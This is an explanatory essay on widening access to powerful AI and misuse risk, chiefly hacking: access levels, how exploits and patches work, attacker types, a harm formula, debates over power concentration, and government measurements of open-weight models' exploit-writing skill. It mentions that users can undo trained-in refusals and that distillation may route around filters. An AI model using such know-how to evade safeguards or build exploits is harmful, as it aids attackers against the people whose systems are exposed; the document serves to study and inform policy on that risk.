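# Wider access to powerful AI and the risk of misuse

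## What does democratising AI mean, and who are the bad actors?

Democratising artificial intelligence (AI) usually means spreading capable AI systems from the few companies that build them to everyone else. Each system is built around a model, a very large set of numbers (its parameters, or weights) adjusted through training on text and other data to produce useful answers. Frontier models, the most capable at a given time, can write software and work through long technical tasks. Some developers sell access to their models over the internet, and others publish models that anyone can download.

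Most people who gain access to powerful AI use it for ordinary work, but a small number want to steal, spy or sabotage. The technology is "dual-use", meaning that it has both beneficial and harmful applications. For example, a model that helps programmers find mistakes in their own code may also help thieves find mistakes in code they want to attack. Worries about misuse extend to propaganda, fraud and biology, but software security has the most evidence because researchers can tell whether an attempted break-in worked and measure how long it took and what it cost.

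### Four meanings of democratisation

Companies use the word "democratisation" loosely, and commentators often talk past one another as a result. The governance researcher Elizabeth Seger, in *What Do We Mean When We Talk About “AI Democratization”?*, separated four meanings:

- Democratising use makes AI cheaper and easier to operate, so that people without technical training can benefit from it.
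- Democratising development lets more people help to design, adapt and build AI systems, for instance by publishing a model for download or by offering tools that need no programming.
- Democratising benefits spreads the value that AI creates, chiefly the profits, through the state, philanthropy or the market.
- Democratising governance gives more people influence over decisions about whether, how and by whom AI should be built, used and shared.

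These overlap. When Seger and four co-authors turned the essay into a paper, they changed "benefits" to "profits" because people also benefit from using and developing AI, as she explained in a podcast interview with Daniel Filan.

Democratising the use, development or benefits of AI means widening access to something, whereas democratising its governance can also lead to restrictions, as democratic decisions do with speed limits, firearms and medicines. Seger gives the example of Stable Diffusion, a dual-use image generator that Stability AI made freely available for download in 2022. The company made that decision alone, on everyone's behalf, though its chief executive said it trusted the public more than a "centralized, unelected entity".

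The argument about misuse concerns the use and development of AI. If more people can use or alter a capable model, more of them will have bad intentions, and some will alter it for harmful ends. Taxing AI profits and sharing out the proceeds doesn't give anyone a new means of causing harm. Governance affects misuse indirectly, because somebody has to decide what limits to set. Wider use can improve those decisions by showing people what AI can do, and Seger agreed with Filan that the release of ChatGPT taught the public a good deal about this. She advised people who mean "make the system more accessible" to say exactly that, because greater access is neither good nor bad in itself.

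### Levels of access

How well a developer can prevent misuse depends on how much access it gives people to the model. It relies on safeguards: training the model to refuse harmful requests, filtering requests, monitoring use and banning accounts.

| Level of access | Who can use the model | Monitor use? | Refuse requests? | Ban a user? | Withdraw the model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unreleased model | The developer's staff and chosen testers | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not yet an issue |
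| Vetted access | People or organisations the developer has checked | Yes | Yes, often with looser limits | Yes | Yes |
| Public hosted service | Anyone eligible for an account | Yes | Yes | Yes, though the person may return under another name | Yes |
| Downloadable weights | Anyone with suitable hardware or a hosting company | No | Only by training refusals in beforehand, which users may undo | No | No |

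Developers normally test a new model before releasing it, and sometimes they hesitate to release it even then. Slashdot's *Anthropic, OpenAI Employees Fear Models Are Too Unsafe to Ever Release* (2026) quotes a November report by the news site Axios, which drew on more than two dozen sources. The sources said that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI, two leading American developers, no longer believed the companies could safely release their strongest internal models. Holding a model back works only while the weights stay secret. Stability AI had planned to offer Stable Diffusion as a hosted service before publishing the weights, but somebody leaked them 12 days after the hosted release, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023).

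A developer can offer the same model through both vetted and public access. In November 2026, Anthropic released a single underlying model under two names (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). The public can use Claude Fable 5.2, which has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology. Organisations doing beneficial work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Claude Mythos 5.2. *Claude Fable 5.2 brings big gains in coding and robotics* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 lacks those safeguards. The arrangement goes back to the restricted release of an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview. OpenAI similarly reserves unrestricted use of its models with strong hacking skills for vetted security researchers and for government and corporate partners, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026).

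Both are closed models, meaning that people can use them only through a service the developer controls. Requests go to computers that the developer owns or rents, so the developer can inspect or decline each request, cut off a customer, or switch the model off. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026, then suspended access to both and later restored it. Gangwar attributes such withdrawals to government directives.

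None of this is possible once a developer has published the weights. An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download, run and alter, and every downloaded copy works without the developer's help. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) notes that outsiders have little or no ability to monitor a model running on a user's own hardware. Many honest users want open-weight models because the models don't depend on the developer. A hospital or a law firm can keep sensitive data on its own machines, and a researcher can be sure that the version she tested last year will still exist next year.

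People who are allowed to download a model may still lack the hardware to run it. Solaiman and colleagues estimated that running even a compressed version of Llama 3.1 405B, a large open-weight model from Meta, took at least eight specialised chips at about $25,000 each, or $200,000 before the cost of servers. For DeepSeek v3, a Chinese model, they put the minimum at $256,000. Those prices date from early 2025 and overstate the barrier for most people, who can rent the hardware or pay a hosting company for each request. Small models that imitate a larger one can run on a personal computer, though they are less capable. Hosting companies have some control over misuse because they can monitor and ban customers, but a customer who dislikes one host's rules can take the same weights elsewhere.

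A developer can also widen access in steps. The best-known early attempt was the release of GPT-2, a text-writing model from OpenAI. *Better language models and their implications* (February 2019) announced that OpenAI would hold back the full model of 1.5 billion parameters, for fear that people would use it for misleading news, impersonation, spam and phishing (messages that trick people into giving up passwords or money). OpenAI published a version less than a tenth of the size, followed by larger ones in May and August, and used the intervals to study misuse with outside partners. One partner, a terrorism research centre at the Middlebury Institute, showed that extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda. By August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and the Georgetown research centre CSET also describes several replications, in whole or in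 part, during that year. When OpenAI nevertheless published the full version in November, it reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far", but conceded that it could not know of every threat and that motivated actors could build such models themselves. This does not show whether the delay prevented harm, since a model too weak to do much damage would have produced the same result. Oren Etzioni, whose own institute had staged the release of a similar model, told MIT Technology Review that he applauded the intent but doubted that the fanfare was warranted. In 2020 OpenAI chose to offer its next models through a hosted service, partly because nobody can adjust access to an open model after harmful applications appear.

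### Flaws, exploits and patches

GPT-2 raised fears about text, but much of the concern about today's models is about breaking into computers. The easiest way to learn the vocabulary of that subject is through a familiar example, the prompt to restart a web browser to install an update.

Suppose a browser's programmers made a mistake in the code that displays images, and a malicious web page could use it to read a visitor's saved passwords. The mistake is a vulnerability, a flaw in software that can be used to break its security. A working program or procedure that uses the flaw is an exploit. Many vulnerabilities never lead to an exploit, because some are too hard to use and others give an intruder nothing worth having.

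The flaw is called a zero-day while the browser's maintainers don't know about it, because they have had zero days to fix it, and users have no fix to install. Then a security researcher finds the flaw and reports it. The maintainers write a corrected piece of code, called a patch, and send it out as an update, usually with a short public notice. The flaw is then an N-day, a publicly known vulnerability that is not yet fixed on every device, where N is the number of days since it became public.

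A user who restarts the browser that afternoon is safe from this flaw, but one who postpones the restart for three weeks stays exposed during that time, even though the flaw is now public. The time between a fix becoming public and users installing it is called the patch gap. Browsers are among the easier cases because they download their own updates and need only a restart. A factory or hospital may have to test an update first, then find a time when it can stop the machine.

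The attacker's speed therefore matters most for N-days. Axios reported in June 2026 that Anthropic had tested Mythos on an N-day in the Windows kernel, the core of the operating system, and that the model produced an exploit in 31 minutes. This is a single result, and the model did not have to discover the flaw. But even a careful organisation may take far longer than half an hour to install an update.

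Security researchers also write exploits, with permission, to prove that a flaw is serious enough to deserve a quick fix. Bad actors differ in lacking permission and in how they use the exploit, and a model can't reliably detect either from a request. An exploit is also only one part of a crime, because the criminal still has to choose a victim, gain something from the break-in and avoid arrest.

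### Who the attackers are

*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), OpenAI's account of the GPT-2 release, divides malicious actors into three tiers by skill and resources. It was written with the misuse of text in mind, but its tiers also apply well enough to hacking if one considers what limited each group before capable AI.

Novices, including curious teenagers, resentful former employees and small-time fraudsters, lacked skill. They could use other people's tools to attack computers that were missing old updates, but they seldom knew why a tool failed and could not write a new exploit. Easy interfaces matter a great deal for this group. Solaiman and colleagues point out that a well-designed chat window lets doctors and teachers use AI without technical training, and does the same for malicious people who know little about computers.

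The main shortage for criminal groups was labour. They run something like a business, and the better ones have competent programmers or can hire them, but they could not give every potential victim their full attention. Somebody had to study the target, write convincing messages in the right language, find the valuable files and negotiate the payment. This work was worthwhile for a large company that might pay a large ransom, but rarely for a village dentist, who received mass-produced spam instead. A group that can automate part of the work can profitably attack smaller victims, even if its methods do not improve.

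State-backed groups work for a government or with its support, and they usually want secrets or the ability to disrupt an adversary. They have had skilled people and patience, but they were limited by money. Only some governments could pay for a standing team able to find zero-days. Even those governments had to save them for targets such as a ministry or an arms manufacturer, because a zero-day is expensive to find and loses much of its value once the victim notices it and the maintainers issue a patch.

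The boundaries between these groups are not firm. Criminals rent tools to novices, and some governments tolerate or employ criminals, so a person without skill could already buy some of it. Uplift, the term for how much more a person can do with an AI model than without it, will therefore differ between groups. A model that explains each step might greatly expand what a novice can attempt but save a state's specialist only a few hours. The specialist might gain more than the novice from a model that easily finds new flaws, because the specialist knows how to use them.

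## Why would wider access spread harm as well as benefit?

Novices, criminal groups and state-backed hackers all had reasons to attack before capable AI existed, but a shortage of skill, labour or money limited what they could attempt. The argument that wider access spreads harm begins with that shortage. It has five premises:

1. The abilities that AI gives people are dual-use.
2. In any large public, some people want to do harm.
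3. Many of those people had the motive but lacked skill, labour or money.
4. Access to a capable model removes that limit for at least some of them.
5. Defences do not improve in step.

The first four premises imply that wider access brings new harm as well as new benefit. With a powerful model, someone who could not have broken into a clinic's computers last year can do it this year, while thousands of clinics use the same model to write letters and check their software. This does not necessarily make people less safe overall, because the clinics may fix more security flaws than the new intruders find. The conclusion that people are less safe overall also depends on the fifth premise, and only evidence can show whether that premise is true.

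People accept some danger in exchange for useful things such as cars, so wider access could be justified even if it reduced safety overall. Anderljung and Hazell (2023) describe a "Misuse-Use Tradeoff", in which a restriction may reduce legitimate use more than it reduces misuse. They still think some capabilities will warrant targeted restrictions, such as limits on who can use a model or ways of tracing its output to a user.

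Hardly anyone disputes that the same AI abilities can be used for good or harm. *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence* (2024) gives the example of pattern-recognition software, which can detect unusual activity on a network or help an attack avoid detection. In *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability* (2026), the security technologist Bruce Schneier argues that developers can't teach a model to repair flaws in code without also teaching it to exploit them, just as medical schools can't teach doctors to treat poisoning without also teaching them how to poison.

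### Skill and ability

Schneier focuses on the difference between skill (knowing how to do something) and ability (being able to get it done). For most of history people needed skill to have ability, but computers let them have ability without it. In 1998 seven members of the hacker group L0pht told a US Senate committee that they could take down the internet in 30 minutes. Schneier regards this as partly bravado, but hacking at that level did require skill. "Script kiddies", a term of contempt for people who run attack tools that others have written, needed very little. As the tools spread, the number of potential attackers grew. Schneier expects AI to increase that number much faster, because a model can carry out an attack with little direction. Skilled attackers still get more out of it.

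Schneier also worries about who will gain these abilities. Any doctor could explain how to poison someone, and any bridge engineer knows where to put explosives, yet doctors who murder and engineers who commit terrorism are rare. He thinks this is because long training teaches a moral code along with the knowledge, and people who get the ability from a machine skip that training. He gives no figures for this. One reader commented under the essay that dangerous people seldom finish the training, since it takes years of self-control and teachers tend to fail students who alarm them. Under either explanation, a model that anyone can consult lets people bypass the training.

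It is still uncertain how many people want to do harm and lack only the ability. Another of Schneier's readers objected that anybody who wants to kill can already find a way, and that most people don't because treating others well is more rewarding. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes a contrary view from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who was writing mainly about biology. He described most individual bad actors as disturbed and unpredictable, and thought the unskilled ones might gain most from AI that made mass killing easier. These crimes are so rare that there is little evidence to settle the question. It is more likely that many people would hack if they had the ability, because far more people are tempted by money than by mass murder.

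### Putting numbers on the argument

A simple formula shows how the premises combine:

*expected harm per year = willing people × share able × attempts each × success rate × damage per success*

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) uses nearly the same formula, but with a single term for the number of attackers. Splitting that term into the number of people willing to attack and the share of them who are able to makes it easier to see what wider access changes.

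Suppose, using invented figures, that 10,000 people are willing to break into small businesses' computers and 1% of them, or 100 people, are able to. Each makes five attempts a year, one attempt in ten succeeds, and each success costs the victim $20,000. Together they cause $1 million of harm a year through 50 successful attacks. If AI raises the share who are able from 1% to 20% and nothing else changes, 2,000 attackers cause $20 million of harm a year. For the harm to return to $1 million through a lower success rate alone, that rate would have to fall from 10% to 0.5%.

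| Invented scenario | Attackers | Attempts a year | Success rate | Successes a year | Harm a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 100 | 500 | 10% | 50 | $1 million |
| AI spreads, defences unchanged | 2,000 | 10,000 | 10% | 1,000 | $20 million |
| AI spreads, newcomers are clumsier | 2,000 | 10,000 | 2.4% on average | 240 | $4.8 million |
| AI spreads, defences keep pace | 2,000 | 10,000 | 0.5% | 50 | $1 million |

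In the scenario with less skilled newcomers, the original 100 attackers still succeed 10% of the time, and the 1,900 new ones succeed only 2% of the time. The average success rate falls by about three quarters, but the harm is nearly five times what it was. A security team could easily mistake the lower rate for progress, but it is weak evidence that defenders are winning unless someone also counts the attempts.

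AI may also change the other terms. If it also doubled the number of attempts per person, the success rate would have to fall to a fortieth of its old value to keep total harm the same. Damage per success could fall if the newcomers attack small targets such as dental practices, or rise if a model helps them find the most valuable files. The number of willing people could also change, since easy crime tempts more people and arrests deter some.

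Attackers who use the same method tend to fail together, so a fall to a twentieth asks less of defenders than it seems to. An anonymous reader commented under Schneier's essay that a defence that stops one script kiddie stops them all, although a hole that lets one in may let in everybody. If 2,000 attackers rely on the same flaw, a single update can stop all of them on every machine whose owner installs it.

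Murray and colleagues tried to put realistic numbers into the formula. They modelled nine cyberattack scenarios without AI, then estimated how AI would change each term. A panel of nine security experts made the estimates for one scenario, and the researchers also used language models as simulated experts to produce more estimates. In seven of the nine scenarios, the best AI systems at the time of the experiments raised the expected damage. No single term explained the increase, and AI did not consistently help low-level attackers more than high-level ones.

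These figures are judgments, not counts of attacks. The human experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about success rates, and the simulated experts often expected less uplift than the humans did. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers. Still, their work makes it plausible that AI affects several terms at once, so looking only at the number of new attackers could miss much of the change.

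### The vulnerable world hypothesis

In the formula, harm grows in proportion to the number of attackers. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom considered technologies so destructive that a few attackers could cause a catastrophe. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial technologies, grey ones are moderately harmful or mixed, and a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. A ball can't be put back once drawn. Bostrom thinks humanity has so far avoided a black ball through luck rather than particular care or wisdom.

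Bostrom's best-known illustration is "easy nukes". Most people can't build a real atomic bomb because it needs kilograms of plutonium or enriched uranium, and making either is hard and costly. Bostrom imagines that physics had turned out differently and anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with glass, metal and a battery. A government that learned the secret could try to close every physics department, but scientists elsewhere would rediscover it, and nobody could confiscate all the glass. Some people would use the weapon out of hatred, for extortion, because of a delusion, or just to see what would happen, and even if no single person could devastate civilisation, hundreds might each destroy a city.

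The hypothesis is that if technological development continues, the devastation of civilisation will at some point become extremely likely unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". This condition has three features:

- States cannot monitor and intercept people reliably enough to stop every individual or small group from doing something highly illegal.
- No reliable mechanism exists for solving global coordination problems when countries' vital security interests are at stake.
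- People and states have a wide range of motives, and a few actors, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at high cost to themselves.

Bostrom defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or the loss of more than half of global economic output for over a decade. He considers it an open question whether the hypothesis is true, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

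A more destructive weapon can be harder to make and still cause a catastrophe. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to make one small nuclear bomb, most cities would probably survive. If the same team could instead release a disease that killed billions, one success anywhere would be enough. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million, or more than 8,000 people worldwide, belongs to the "apocalyptic residual" of people willing to cause such destruction. He estimates that halving their number would lower the risk by perhaps 5% or 10%, because nobody knows in advance whether devastation would take one such person or thousands. In the formula, by contrast, halving the number of willing people halves the harm.

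Hacking partly fits this description. An attack tool costs almost nothing to copy, and the necessary equipment is already in most homes, so banning it would be as hopeless as banning the materials for easy nukes. Police have trouble stopping a person in one country from attacking a computer in another, and governments that benefit from hackers have little reason to help.

However, the differences between cybercrime and the kind of vulnerability Bostrom describes matter more than the similarities. Bostrom notes that such a vulnerability can close again if an affordable protection appears, and with software this happens all the time. Programmers can repair a flaw and copy the fix to millions of machines as easily as a criminal copies the exploit. Most of the damage is also recoverable, since a company can restore its files from a backup and a bank can refund a customer. The typical hacker wants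 money, so the fear of prison may deter him, and he has no reason to want the world economy to collapse. Murray and colleagues cite an estimate that cybercrime costs hundreds of billions of dollars. That is less than 1% of world output, compared with the 50% in Bostrom's definition.

Some computer attacks do permanent harm. Nobody can take back a stolen medical record or military secret, a power cut can kill patients, and many old devices never receive a fix. The worst case would probably be an attack on many essential systems at once through software they all share. Ordinary ransomware, which locks files until the victim pays, is a poor argument for the measures Bostrom considers.

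Those measures are extreme. Bostrom says states might need to monitor everyone in real time to prevent individuals from using a black-ball technology. He describes a "High-tech Panopticon" in which each citizen wears a device with cameras and microphones, and calculates that at $140 per person a year it would cost less than 1% of world output. He does not recommend building it and warns that such powers could protect a despot or fall into the hands of fanatics. The economist Robin Hanson, in a reply also titled *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, objected that anyone seeking new reasons for more governance should look equally hard for new dangers in it.

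### Does restriction concentrate power?

The word "misuse" covers two dangers. One is that weak actors gain dangerous abilities, as when a fraudster learns to break into banks. The other is that strong actors use AI to gain far more power over everybody else, as when a president uses it to monitor opponents and stay in office illegally. Wider access increases the danger from weak actors if defences lag, but it may reduce the danger from strong ones because more people would have the means to resist.

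Misuse by customers and misuse by powerful people require different remedies. Refusals, request filters and account bans restrict a developer's customers, but they do little to restrain a chief executive or a government with authority over the model. Restraining powerful people takes transparency, checks on what insiders do and institutions able to overrule them. The remedies overlap somewhat. If a model refuses to help with a coup, an executive would have to obtain a version without safeguards, and a company can require several people to approve that.

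Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI teaching and research group fast.ai, made an early case against restricting access, based on the danger from strong actors. His *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) responded to a proposal to set safety standards for frontier models and perhaps license their development. Howard argued that a developer can't guarantee that a general-purpose model is harmless, just as a pen manufacturer can't guarantee that nobody will write a blackmail note with its pen. In his view, preventing misuse would require keeping the public away from the model itself and offering only a narrow, controlled service, which would give the few people with full access an enormous advantage over everyone else.

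Howard also did not expect the restriction to hold. A model is a file of numbers that a thief can copy or an insider can sell, and he estimated that a rich company or a government could train its own for about $100 million. He thought large companies, states and successful criminals would end up with full access, while honest people would have only the narrow service. He compared this to reserving education and the vote for an elite. He preferred to punish harmful uses and protect sensitive facilities such as laboratories. He accepted that some people would abuse open models, but expected most to "create, and to protect".

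In the formula, a leak to one criminal group raises the share of willing people who are able to cause harm by less than a public release does, unless the group passes the model on. Punishing harmful use also works poorly against hackers whom the police can't identify or reach. Neither of these replies refutes Howard's warning about powerful insiders.

Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, made a more optimistic case in *The Future is for Everyone* in August 2026. He argued that safety with "superintelligence", meaning AI that exceeds human abilities, depends on a balance of power. He reasoned that if only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person would win cases unfairly, but if everybody had one, the courts would work better than they do now. Similarly, one person with a superintelligent hacker could break into almost anything, but if everyone had one, people would use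 it to strengthen every system. He added that law enforcement and other defenders would have more computing power than criminals, and sometimes better models. He described keeping AI in the hands of a few as "an extreme concentration of power".

Zuckerberg has a commercial interest in this conclusion, since Meta plans to offer AI agents to billions of people. That does not make him wrong, but his thought experiment compares only the two extremes. His choice of a court also helps his case, because a lawsuit has two known parties and a judge to enforce the rules. On the internet, a hacker can choose among millions of victims without warning, and many of them will not have installed the latest update.

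David Wroe of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute challenged the comparison in Open Forum's *Balance of terror*. He noted that Cold War strategists spent their careers working out how to keep a nuclear balance stable with essentially two players, while Zuckerberg proposes one with 8.3 billion. The world might also go through a period of severe attacks before any balance emerged. Wroe disagreed that the alternative is to hand AI to a central government and one or two companies. He argued that elected governments could regulate access and answer to voters for their decisions.

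Anthropic's split release of Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 shows that a middle course is possible. It also partly supports Howard's argument, because a private company decides who gets the less restricted version.

Wroe's most pointed criticism, that Zuckerberg exempted biology from his own strategy, is a little too strong. Zuckerberg still expects faster science to be the answer in the long term, but he calls for more humility about biological risk, wants developers to keep reducing it in their models, and would control the physical production of harmful materials. He evidently does not trust a balance of power to be enough when one successful attack could be catastrophic. Bostrom's distinction between weapons that require many users and weapons that require only one helps explain why somebody might favour wide access for hacking but more caution for biology.

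Some critics who share Zuckerberg's dislike of concentrated power doubt that his plan would reduce it. Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who has argued for decades for broadly distributed AI, distinguished a balance of power among a system's users from a balance of power over the system itself (Shimabukuro, 2026). If everyone's AI runs on Meta's computers under Meta's licences, power may be balanced among users while Meta still controls the AI they all use. Zuckerberg partly anticipated this objection by promising to publish some models openly and to give Meta's independent directors power over the safety criteria for releases. The technology newsletter Platformer objected instead that Zuckerberg presents safety as a question of who holds AI, when people may not be able to control AI systems at all.

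*Would concentration of power be bad, given offense-dominant weapons?*, a post by someone who works on limiting the spread of dangerous AI, argues that some concentration of power may be necessary for survival. If advanced AI makes extremely destructive weapons cheap, and the cost of training such AI keeps falling, then somebody must have enough power to stop the AI from spreading. This argument depends heavily on the weapons favouring attack, and is much weaker for threats that defenders can fix cheaply.

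### Which premises do the two sides dispute?

Howard and Zuckerberg both accept that AI is dual-use and that some people will try to abuse it. They disagree with advocates of restriction on other points, and their objections sometimes differ from each other's.

Zuckerberg doubts that a lack of ability is all that stops dangerous people from causing harm with biology. He observes that bad actors have been able to make harmful compounds for decades but have rarely caused a significant problem, perhaps because there is less money in it than in cyberattacks. By the same reasoning, the case that people lack only ability is strong for hacking, where he accepts that there is a financial motive.

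Howard denies that restriction works, but strictly speaking this does not contradict any of the five premises. They concern what wider access does, and he is arguing about whether anyone can prevent it. Schneier, for example, believes both that wider ability puts people in danger and that guardrails and monitoring will fail in the long term because small open models will circulate without them. He proposes using AI to strengthen defences as fast as possible.

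The sharpest disagreement is over whether defences will improve at the same pace, and much of it concerns timing. Zuckerberg argues that widely used open-source software has proved more secure because more people can find and fix its flaws. Wroe replies that this record concerns accidental bugs, whereas the worry about open models is deliberate misuse. But Zuckerberg's firmest claim is about a future in which AI has made most of the world's code verifiably secure. For the near term, he proposes that developers share unfinished versions of new models with the government so that its engineers can start repairing critical systems before the public release. This head start for defenders makes sense only if giving everyone access at the same time would leave important systems exposed.

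The invented example shows how much timing could matter. Suppose the number of attackers jumps from 100 to 2,000 at once, and defenders then use the same model so well that the attackers' success rate halves every year. Annual harm starts at $20 million and drops below the old level of $1 million in the sixth year, so Zuckerberg would be right about the long run. But harm over the first five years would total $38.75 million instead of $5 million, and if the improvement continued, the savings would take another 35 years to make up the difference.

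If defenders got the model two years before everyone else, and the success rate halved on the same schedule, the harm over the first five years would fall to $10.25 million. Honest members of the public would have to wait two years for the model's benefits, and the plan would work only if nobody else could offer attackers an equally capable model in the meantime.

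## How quickly do new capabilities reach everyone?

The two-year head start in the last example is much longer than any that researchers have measured for hacking skills. In most tests in 2026, the capability lag (the number of months by which open-weight models trail the best closed models) was four to seven months, so a skill that only a few companies control in April tends to be available to anyone by the autumn.

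### Why the richest developers come first

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, traced the spread of AI skills to the falling cost of training. Getting an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Chips had become cheaper for the work they do, and researchers had found methods that needed less computation. In the paper's model, money buys computation and computation buys performance:

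*performance = f(g(money))*

Here *g* is the computation that hardware delivers for a given sum, and *f* is the performance that training methods get from that computation. Both improve over time, which has two effects. The access effect is that a fixed level of performance gets cheaper, so more developers can afford it. The performance effect is that a fixed sum buys a better model, so the developer with the most money can build something nobody has had before.

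Suppose a dangerous skill appears once a model reaches a certain level of performance. The price of reaching that level keeps falling, and each developer acquires the skill when the price drops to what it can spend. The richest developer therefore gets there first and the others follow in order of budget. If budgets stay fixed and the price halves every *h* months, a developer with one *k*th of the leader's budget arrives late by:

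*lag in months = h × log₂ k*

Pilz and colleagues cite estimates that the computing power a dollar buys doubled about every two years, and that better methods halved the computation needed for image recognition every nine months. Together, those rates would halve the price of a given level of performance about every six and a half months. If budgets stayed fixed, a developer with half the leader's budget would be about six and a half months behind, and one with a tenth of it about 22 months behind. Language models may not follow the same rates. The biggest spenders have also raised their budgets faster than everyone else and keep some of their methods secret, which lengthens the lag.

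The leaders' advantage shrinks when there is a limit to how well a task can be done. Software has read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so spending heavily to improve it would now achieve almost nothing. Hacking has no obvious limit, but any particular hacking test has a maximum score, so it can't be used to compare good models once they all pass it.

Most people will never train a large model, whatever the price. They get one when a developer that can afford the training publishes the weights. A new capability therefore reaches the public as soon as one developer following the leaders matches it and publishes its model, even if all the others keep theirs closed. In 2026, the followers that mattered most for hacking were Chinese companies, chiefly Z.ai and Moonshot AI.

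### The measured lags

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, has the most detailed measurements. It comes from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which has tested the hacking skills of advanced models since 2023. AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, ranging from some that a data analyst could manage to some that require ten years of security experience. It also gave each model ten runs at "The Last Ones", a simulated company network of about 20 machines on which an attacker has to complete 32 steps in order. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete them all.

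On the short tasks, Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June, performed about as well as the best closed models from February. On the network, it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released almost seven months earlier. AISI gives the network result less weight because it has few such networks and because a model that stalls may lack either hacking skill or the ability to keep a long job going. In earlier internal tests of open-weight models released between January and September 2025, AISI found a lag of 6 to 10 months.

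The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) reached a similar answer using a different method. For its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI downloaded the weights, ran the model on its own servers and combined several hacking tests into one statistical scale. GLM-5.2 scored level with Claude Opus 4.6, which was released in February.

The research group Epoch AI also combines many tests into one scale. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reported that GLM-5.3, the next Z.ai model, scored about the same as closed models had six to seven months earlier. The newest measurement, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (December 2026), uses three new simulated networks with better security to compare a Moonshot model with the one Anthropic launched in June.

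| Measurement | Test | Open-weight model | Closed models at the same level | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, July 2026 | 70 short tasks | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | 70 short tasks | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | 32-step network | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | Several hacking tests combined | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
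| Barry, October 2026 | Several hacking tests combined | GLM-5.3 | The best of 6–7 months earlier | 6–7 months |
| AISI, December 2026 | Three better-defended networks | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Mythos 5 | 4 months to release, 5 to public weights |

The gap fell from 6–10 months to 4–7, but later figures do not show it continuing to shrink. AISI concluded in December that it had "broadly held" since July. For general ability, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an average lag of about three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026, so that gap has not shrunk either. However, the models that anyone can download have clearly become more capable.

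### Months behind and ability behind

The lag in months between open-weight and closed models measures how long ago the best closed models were as capable as open-weight models are now, not how much the closed models have improved since. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in capability that AISI had seen, and for a few months open-weight models were far less capable than the best closed models even though the lag was short.

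AISI and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3, which Moonshot released on 16 July. One part of the test was ExploitBench, a public benchmark made at Carnegie Mellon University that covers 41 known vulnerabilities in V8, the component of the Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. A model receives a vulnerable version of V8 along with the patch, and scores points for how much control its exploit gains. Kimi K3 scored 32%, against 24% for GLM-5.2, according to CAISI (2026). Shen (2026) reports in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* that the top American models averaged 76.2%. Those models achieved the most serious outcome, running code of the attacker's choice, on an average of 20 of the 41 vulnerabilities, while Kimi K3 achieved it on none.

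On The Last Ones, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the best American models. But Kimi K3 finished the whole attack in one run out of ten, while the two strongest closed models finished it in six and seven. Three and a half months earlier, no model had publicly finished it.

Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) caution in *Sovereign by necessity?* that Kimi K3's overall hacking score is less certain than other models' scores because it rests on ExploitBench alone. They add that the testers switched off the American models' outer safeguards, such as request filters, to see the most those models could do, so a member of the public using the ordinary service would have got less help.

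Kimi K3 lagged much further on exploits than on general tests. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* offers an explanation based on distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. Anthropic's filters block advanced requests about attacking computers, so a developer training a model on Claude's answers would find few about such attacks to copy. This explanation is plausible but unproven, and it would apply only to developers who rely on copying. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported in August that Z.ai had taken a different approach with GLM-5.3, letting the model practise security tasks in controlled environments. GLM-5.3 did much better on exploits than Kimi K3, but still fell well short of the best American models.

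### From Mythos Preview to GLM-5.3

The best-documented case of a dangerous skill spreading took less than five months:

- **7 April 2026:** Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and withheld it from general release, as Chmura (2026), in *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk*, records. Selected defenders received access.
- **30 April:** AISI reported that GPT-5.5 had finished The Last Ones in two runs out of ten, against three for Mythos Preview. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) remarked that the defenders' head start was disappearing faster than expected.
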